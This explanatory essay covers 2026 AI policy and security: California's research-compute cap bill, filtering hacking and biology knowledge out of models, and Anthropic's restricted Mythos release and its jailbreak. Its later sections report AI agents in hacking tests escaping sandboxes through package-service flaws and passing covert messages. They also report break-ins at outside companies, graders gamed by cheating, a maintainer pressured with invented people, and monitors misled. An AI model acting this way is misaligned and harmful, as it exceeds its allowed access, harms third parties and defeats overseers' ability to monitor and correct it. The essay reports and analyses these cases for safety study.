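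The start date may be the hardest part to meet. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. California laws usually take effect at the start of the following year, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to treat them as urgent. Lifland and colleagues fear that even April could be too late. One of them gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by May 2027, and the others expect it later that year. They hope the bill could provide an extra year, but call that quite optimistic.

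*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI spoke in favour of the bill, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hoped Google would support it. The pseudonymous commentator Roon liked other parts of the bill but was uneasy about capping the share of compute used for AI research. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, endorsed the bill but said he would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have feared that the state would enforce it badly or too aggressively.

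### How a cap on research differs from a threshold

Most existing AI laws use a compute threshold, which applies to one model at a time and does not by itself prohibit anything. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. According to PolicyRisk's summary, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and adds duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports for the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

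| Law or bill | What it counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training of one model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment and incident reports |
| California SB 53 | Training of one model above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework and incident reports |
| California AB 1 (bill) | Training of one model above 10²⁵ FLOP | The duties of SB 53, tightened, with outside evaluators inside the company |
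| California SB 27 (bill) | The share of compute used for frontier research, at developers above 10²⁵ FLOP and $1 billion in research spending | A cap on that share and a wait before internal use |

Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced alongside SB 27, would lower the threshold to 10²⁵. But a company whose models exceed any of these thresholds may still train any number of models of any size if it completes the required paperwork and tests.

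A cap on the research share limits a company's whole research programme, but it sets no maximum size for a model. At a site like New Carlisle, 15% of a year's computing is about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A company limited to this could still do one training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's each year, with a little left over for experiments. Someone who thinks models above a certain size are too dangerous to build would therefore also need a cap on training.

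### Revenue, growth and idle capacity

The cap would push companies to sell more AI, and the revenue could pay for more chips. If the extra revenue raised the growth of a company's compute from 3.75-fold to fivefold a year, its research compute would return to its level before the cap after 11 months instead of 13. The state could lower the percentage every quarter to offset this, but companies would then have less reason to invest in serving customers.

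An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute instead of a cap on the share. That limit would not rise with revenue, but it would require an agreed unit for adding up different chips, and officials would have to choose a number that suits companies of very different sizes.

Growth also makes it riskier to end the cap. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to an international plan by the AI Futures Project, under which countries would pause software progress while building up huge amounts of compute. If the agreement broke down, those chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster. A domestic cap poses a smaller version of this risk. When it ended, a company could move chips from customers to research almost overnight and multiply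 its research compute by 4.4. Lifting the cap in steps would reduce the jump, if the government still had the power to require this.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. Mowshowitz expects critics to say the same of the Californian bills, and answers that the bills' serious restrictions apply only to the leading developers. The restrictions would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage against smaller rivals, who could use all their chips for research.

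That is true of the smallest rivals but less true of a company trying to catch up. Under a 15% cap, a developer with $1 billion of compute in research would need another $5.7 billion of compute in other uses. OpenAI and Google already have customers to fill that capacity. A newer company with a large research budget and few customers would have to rent out its chips, leave them idle or shrink its research. The cap would also keep the leaders in roughly their present order, because if they all cut research to the same share, the company with the most chips would still do the most research.

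A rule could reduce this advantage by exempting a fixed amount of research compute before the percentage applies. But a large exemption would recreate another problem Lifland and colleagues found in the bill. Start-ups not covered by the law could do research with the leading developers' newest models, without waiting and without affecting the developers' caps, and then sell the results to those developers.

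### Slowing down alone

A Californian or American cap would not bind developers in China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because it would have no new American models and methods to copy. It also says that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government. China might therefore steal a system that an American company had raced to build, and slowing down would give the company time to improve its security. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could lift the cap.

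In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the US has room to slow down because it actually has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American developers spent 15% of their compute on capabilities research and Chinese developers spent 66%, a ninefold advantage would still give the Americans about twice as much research compute. With the fivefold advantage in Epoch AI's 2025 survey, they would have only about 14% more.

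Neither ratio is conclusive, because both cover all AI computing in each country, and several competing companies each hold part of the American total. Parrack considers whether China might pool its chips while American companies could not. The best-equipped project in the world might then be Chinese, even though the United States had more chips overall. Parrack's case also depends on export controls staying in place.

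Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much a domestic slowdown could achieve. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and relies mainly on domestic rules. He thinks the risks could become very small if people make the right choices. Lifland takes him to mean that this requires little help from other countries, and replies that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

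Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take. If it needs an extra year or two, the United States could plausibly gain most of that time on its own. If it needs ten years, that is longer than any measured lead, and the cap would be useful mainly because an international agreement could take over its auditors, logs and accounting rules.

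## Two ways to limit a model's hacking ability

A cap on research compute slows harmless abilities along with dangerous ones. Developers can instead limit a single dangerous skill, as two tried to do with hacking in 2026. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training and then published the weights. Anthropic left the skill in its Claude Mythos models but restricted who could use it.

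A hacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that makes software insecure, and then write an exploit, the code or input that takes advantage of it. Defenders look for the same flaws to repair them. They also write exploits, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, on 23 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) linked the limits on its hacking ability to growing fears that autonomous AI would make hacking much easier. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the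 open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without these cuts on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, with the usual protections switched on. It passed if it made the program run code the model chose within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

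| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score 57 points above K3's, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. An attacker could recover part of the difference by trying more often. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the model would succeed on about 54% of single tries without the cuts and 43% with them, and the released model would need only two extra tries to match the uncut version. Because some tasks are harder than others, it would need more than two in practice.

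The effect was probably small for two reasons. First, Moonshot started from K3 and could no longer change that model's original training. Second, writing exploits draws heavily on general programming skill. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning. A developer can hardly remove those abilities from a model it sells to programmers.

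Attackers could also switch to DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the released Kimi. The cuts kept Moonshot from setting a new record for open-weight models on this test, but they did not reduce the hacking ability already available for download. Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and it said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that principle, open-weight models could keep getting better at hacking as long as closed models improved first.

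It is unclear how much the cuts weakened the model's other skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains over K3 in every domain and a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. A large loss in programming skill therefore seems unlikely. But these results compare K3.1 Pro with other models, and Maier reports a comparison with the uncut version only for exploits. Moonshot argued that open models help defenders, such as teams that check old code for flaws. A test of exploit writing can't tell those teams whether the cuts made the model miss more flaws or raise more false alarms.

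### Why open-weight developers must change the model itself

A company that keeps its weights secret runs every request on its own computers. It can screen requests, keep records, close accounts and quickly repair a faulty safeguard. Someone who downloads a model can run it without any of these controls, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps only a little, because users can undo this with further training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that people can consistently remove existing protections in several hundred training steps or fewer (each step is one adjustment of the weights). Users sometimes remove a protection by accident while adapting a model to ordinary company documents.

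Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits even without this effort, according to tests by American and British government institutes published by NIST, the US standards agency. But in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached only step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Britain's AI Security Institute nevertheless warned that open-weight models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

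The size of such a model gives some protection. Even at four bits per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 H100s. Few individuals own that much hardware, and retraining the model takes even more. But a criminal group could rent the hardware, and smaller models improve every year.

### Filtering biology out of a small model

*Deep Ignorance* had tested a more thorough kind of removal a year earlier, in biology instead of hacking. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. Before training some of them, they filtered out text that served as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

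Their filter worked in two stages. A program searched each document for terms such as "pathogen" from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and passed immediately. A small classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, could then select which of the remaining documents to discard. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute for training.

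For the main part of training, though, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search had flagged, about one in twelve. This must have removed a lot of harmless science. They used the classifier for only one version, and only in the last 50 billion tokens, where it reduced the share of discarded documents from 9.4% to 5%.

On one form of the test, the filtered models answered questions about the removed material no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, but they left virology and medical genomics out of those tests because the topics overlap heavily with the removed material. The filtered models could therefore be much less useful to a vaccine researcher than the reported averages suggest.

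The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtering remained effective for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best protections added after training. Further training on Wikipedia articles also quickly broke those added protections but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

This attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and using roughly 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker could continue for longer at little expense, but think finding good text would be harder. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Text for restoring hacking skills would be easier to find, since security researchers routinely publish explanations of old flaws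 and working exploits.

The filter also failed when the models were given the missing information with a question. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. A further protection, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped the models from doing well even with the passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

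Moonshot's exploit test resembled these open-book questions, since the model received the source code and a hint. That may be another reason removing security data had so little effect. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts found in a small share of documents. Some hacking knowledge is like this, but a good programmer can also work out an attack by reading the code.

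They point out that a person who can find a dangerous passage with a search engine gains little from a model that repeats it. That is true of a single fact, but less so of a 32-step attack, where most of the difficulty is in using the information.

For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. A company could filter dangerous knowledge out of the weights and let only trusted users connect the model to a library containing that knowledge. Other users would get a model without it, and vetted researchers would lose little. For hacking, Anthropic took the simpler approach of keeping the whole skill in the weights.

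### Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw that an attacker could use to remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

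Anthropic was advertising its own product, and sceptics thought it was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and reached different conclusions for the two parts of hacking. On an index built from about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

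The model's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but the partners had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on an equal budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, received one report of a minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. Britain's AI Security Institute also measured an improvement, though its paper *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* noted that models' hacking ability had already been improving quickly.

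If the trend held, ordinary frontier models would write exploits as well as Mythos Preview by about November 2026. The restricted release could therefore give defenders a head start of roughly seven months, but the benefit would be limited by how quickly people could fix the vulnerabilities the model found.

Repairing the flaws was slower than finding them. Anthropic reported on 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these by hand and confirmed 91% as real and 62% as serious. By then, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report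 more slowly.

More access would not have removed this bottleneck and would have given attackers the same tool, which is a good argument for the restricted release. The excluded organisations also benefited somewhat, because a hospital that installs an updated browser is safer even if it has never used Mythos. But the hospital could not use Mythos to check its own software. Its staff could use weaker public models, which were already useful. In three weeks, customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

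### Sending some requests to a weaker model

Anthropic wrote in the May update that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. Less than three weeks later, on 9 June, it released one to the public, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted for approved users.

Classifiers check what Fable's users ask. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user receives a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is much better than a refusal. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks, though the testers did not try to evade them. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a jailbreak (wording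 that gets a request past the safeguards) that would work on any request. They found none, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

Anthropic said the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Some users were affected much more than others. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus, while someone who plans holidays with Fable might never see the notice. Anthropic's own protein designers reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster. A biologist outside the company had to apply for access to get similar help.

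Even an accurate classifier will mostly stop innocent people, because attackers are rare. If one session in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier flags 5% of all sessions, including every attack, only one flagged session in 500 is an attack. A narrower classifier would stop fewer innocent people but miss more attackers, who can rephrase a request until it gets through.

The safeguards also reduce privacy for business customers. Anthropic began keeping all requests to these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many conversations. A law firm or clinic that had chosen a service because it stored nothing would have to accept this or use a weaker model.

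Customers complained about the interventions. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among different developers' models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. By 1 September, Anthropic had narrowed the safeguards. It said that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions and that some users would see about 60% fewer for cybersecurity. These figures do not show how many of the earlier interventions were mistakes, but Anthropic evidently decided it could do without most of those in medicine.

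In October it also expanded its programme for security professionals, who can now apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, with fewer blocked requests. This helps those who can prove they work in security, which may be harder for a student learning to find flaws or a volunteer maintainer with no employer to vouch for them.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which it also uses for AI chips, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

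CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore cut off all users, including Americans. Opus 4.8 and its other models stayed available.

The government feared that a jailbreak could let Fable's users find software flaws. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic responded that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written evidence. The firm described the order as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. On 26 June the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Both models returned on 1 July, ending a suspension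 that McCann (2026) put at 19 days in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

Researchers at Amazon had reported the jailbreak. To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked it in more than 99% of cases, according to The Free Press Journal. An attacker who can keep trying could still get through. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. To prevent this, the company would have to notice the failed attempts and close the account, which is one use for the records it keeps.

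Anthropic says government testers found both the new and the old safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, cutting off every user was a heavy response to one gap, though officials may not have known on 12 June how narrow the gap was. The government could have kept the models online and asked for a repair, but attackers might have used the jailbreak in the meantime.

The loss to users was limited, because few people could have come to depend on Fable in three days. Subscribers had been promised two weeks of use at no extra charge and got four days. After Fable returned, most plans included it until 7 July for up to half of their weekly limit. Companies with large jobs under way lost more. The payments company Stripe had reported that in early testing Fable changed a 50-million-line program in one day, work that would have taken a team over two months by hand. Defenders who had moved to Mythos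 5 also lost access to it, even though the restricted release was meant to help them.

No government could withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro in this way, because anyone who has downloaded its weights, whether a hospital or a criminal, can keep using them. Anthropic's customers had a stronger model with its dangerous skills under control, but they depended on a company and a government that could take it away within hours.

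### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only after judging its safeguards robust enough. If a developer could not reach the same judgment about a later model, it could restrict that model to its own staff and exclude even chosen outside defenders.

This would be the strictest form of restricted access. Customers couldn't misuse the model, and outsiders couldn't look for jailbreaks or train a competing model on its answers. But someone could still steal the weights, and the model could get out on its own, as Claude models did when they entered outside systems during tests in 2026.

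Internal use can add to the danger if the company mainly uses the model to build a stronger one. California's SB 27 would instead let customers use a new model before its developer can use it for research. People who mainly fear an intelligence explosion have reason to prefer this rule, though those more worried about criminals would prefer to keep the model inside the company.

The public would lose more from an internal-only model than from any other restriction on access. Fable's users got weaker answers to some questions, and Glasswing's partners at least passed on their repairs. With an internal-only model, people outside the company would get only what it chose to share, such as a list of flaws or a new drug. The company would keep the full benefit, which is close to what Bostrom feared from the owners of an oracle. It would also give up the sales that pay for its chips, so the arrangement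 might not last once a competitor released something similar.

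## Break-ins by AI agents under test in 2026

Keeping a model inside a company protects outsiders only if the model stays there. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute acted against real organisations or people outside the test. In the best-documented cases, the agents were taking hacking tests, which developers run to learn how a model could help an attacker and what safeguards it needs.

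Such a test usually runs in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. The agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, from a target inside the sandbox. Testers switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure everything the model can do. A sandbox for an agent is harder to seal than a box for an oracle, because the agent needs tools, software and a target, while the oracle in the early proposals only received questions and returned answers.

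### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exploit-writing tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package service that could go online to fetch new packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and reached the internet through it.

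OpenAI had missed earlier signs. During training runs in May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages in the package service, and on 26 May one of them got online. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, the leaders who handled the crash did not know the agents were exchanging messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July agents were online again and had found a new way to communicate.

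Agents that were stuck on their tasks then searched outside services for the answers. They broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and then into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts on public services without permission. They gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI as well. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports roughly 17,600 actions in total over five days.

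Hugging Face's security staff detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and on 20 July its investigators connected the two events.

The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already got the right flag by cheating, but some had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among the 198 that no model had solved. Some agents read the messages and refused to join in, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

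OpenAI afterwards locked away the internal research model that had done most of the damage and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company had said in July that it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity".

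### Four cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude models had entered real systems. In August the company found a fourth case, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

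A contractor called Irregular had built the tests. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Seven runs led to break-ins.

| Model | Runs | What it entered | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Outside systems, after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth by September |
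| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that installed harmful code it had published, then a security company's database | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's online application, after a search of about 9,000 targets | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

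Mythos 5 had published its code on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's automatic checks removed the code after about an hour. The organisations in the first three cases noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so without the review these break-ins might never have been discovered.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. The tests have since resumed under rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also apply to outside testers. By default the sandbox has no internet access, and someone must verify this before every test. Testers should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. The prompt must give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims that may turn out to be false, such as "You do not have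 internet access". A monitor must watch each run and end it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

### A British test with the internet left on

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected its agents to the internet to give them the resources of a capable human attacker. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 runs in all, to compare the networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

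In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its machines on 28 July, shut everything down within an hour and found no resulting harm. But it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the attacks from succeeding.

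Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is far higher than the six in 141,006 from Anthropic's first review, but it is unclear how many of those 141,006 runs had a working internet connection. AISI's figure is a better measure of what this model did when it could reach the internet, at least on very hard tasks. Some of AISI's prompts also contained a mistake that made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules.

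Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. In August, CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express described Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### Configuration errors or fragile isolation

Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, saw the first two disclosures mainly as failures of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he argued that the outcome still depends on the security basics of the past three decades. Anthropic took a similar view in its first report, calling its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model.

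Much evidence supports this reading. A sealed network would have prevented all four of Anthropic's cases, and AISI opened the connection itself. OpenAI overlooked warnings for weeks, and it estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In later tests, giving a model the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT made it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

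OpenAI's sandbox is the hardest case to explain this way, because engineers had tested it and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. After OpenAI repaired the service, the agents found another way out almost at once. Engineers can close each hole after they discover it, but a test of hacking ability selects for models that find holes first. The package service gave the agents a connection to work on, so they did not need to break out of a fully sealed sandbox. Testers can remove a connection like that one, but even Anthropic's new rules leave one open because the sandbox has to communicate with the model.

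Network configuration also can't explain why an agent carries on once it has evidence that its target is real. In July Anthropic inferred that Claude had attacked real systems because it took them for part of the exercise. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that interpretation because it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

To check, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real network made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the run without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had discounted evidence that stood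 in the way of its task. It described this as biased reasoning, and the willingness to do harm for a narrow task as recklessness.

The same method weakened the July report's most reassuring result, that the internal research model had stopped its attack on its own. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually continued. Opus 4.7 responded better to correction and was much less likely to proceed when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer prompts should help with some models.

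AISI's own researchers reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5 after rebuilding the British test as a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed the same problems to a lesser degree.

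Both readings are therefore partly right. Faulty configuration let Claude reach the internet, and the models' conduct turned an open connection into an attack. Ordinary engineering can make another accident like Anthropic's unlikely. It offers less assurance where some connection has to stay open, because the defence then depends on the model not finding unknown flaws or on its restraint. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

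Monitors help, but the model can mislead them. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

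### Isolation against realism

A sealed test protects outsiders but can understate a model's abilities. Real attackers look things up, download tools and deceive people. A model that fails without doing these things might succeed with them, and a developer who trusted the sealed result could release it with too few safeguards. AISI learned that Mythos 5 would invent people to pressure a stranger because the model had a real maintainer to target. The finding was useful, but the maintainer had never agreed to take part.

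Testers have some options between open internet access and none. They can load the software an agent is likely to need in advance, which would have blocked the route OpenAI's agents used to get out. But an agent would then fail any task that required a package they had left out, and its low score would look like low ability. Testers can also build imitation websites and people, at considerable expense. AISI now requires a reason for every grant of internet access and is adding finer controls on what agents can reach. Anthropic accepts that some tests may need a connection, and will work with outside testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

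Another weakness of imitations is that models increasingly suspect them. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its conduct. Joe O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how this can spoil a result if a model deliberately underperforms or acts more safely and cooperatively than it otherwise would.

The break-ins also suggest that a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may behave worse, because it treats the harm as imaginary. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time checking whether its internet was real and concluded that it was on a complete copy. More realistic imitations would not necessarily prevent this mistake, since a model that knows how good they are has more reason to doubt the real internet. For the same reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful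 behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it thinks it is in a simulation.

### From 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic's later models did much better in tests of this kind. In one, the company deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often a model used login details or files from outside it. Mythos 5 used them in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The improvement was smaller in an earlier Anthropic test that imitated the PyPI case, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%.

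The testers had left openings in the sandbox on purpose, and using a file from outside it can be far less serious than breaking into a company. The 3.1% therefore doesn't measure the chance that Mythos 5.2 would escape from a sound sandbox or attack a stranger's systems. Even a low rate can produce many cases when developers run tests in bulk. If the rate held across 10,000 similar runs, the model would go outside the sandbox in about 310 of them.

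It is also unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a setting the model believed was real. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that reviewers who could inspect the model's internal workings linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of Anthropic's audits, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

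A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one unusual task, so it can't show what caused the drop from 39% to 3.1%. But it shows why that drop alone is weak evidence of how a model behaves outside a test.

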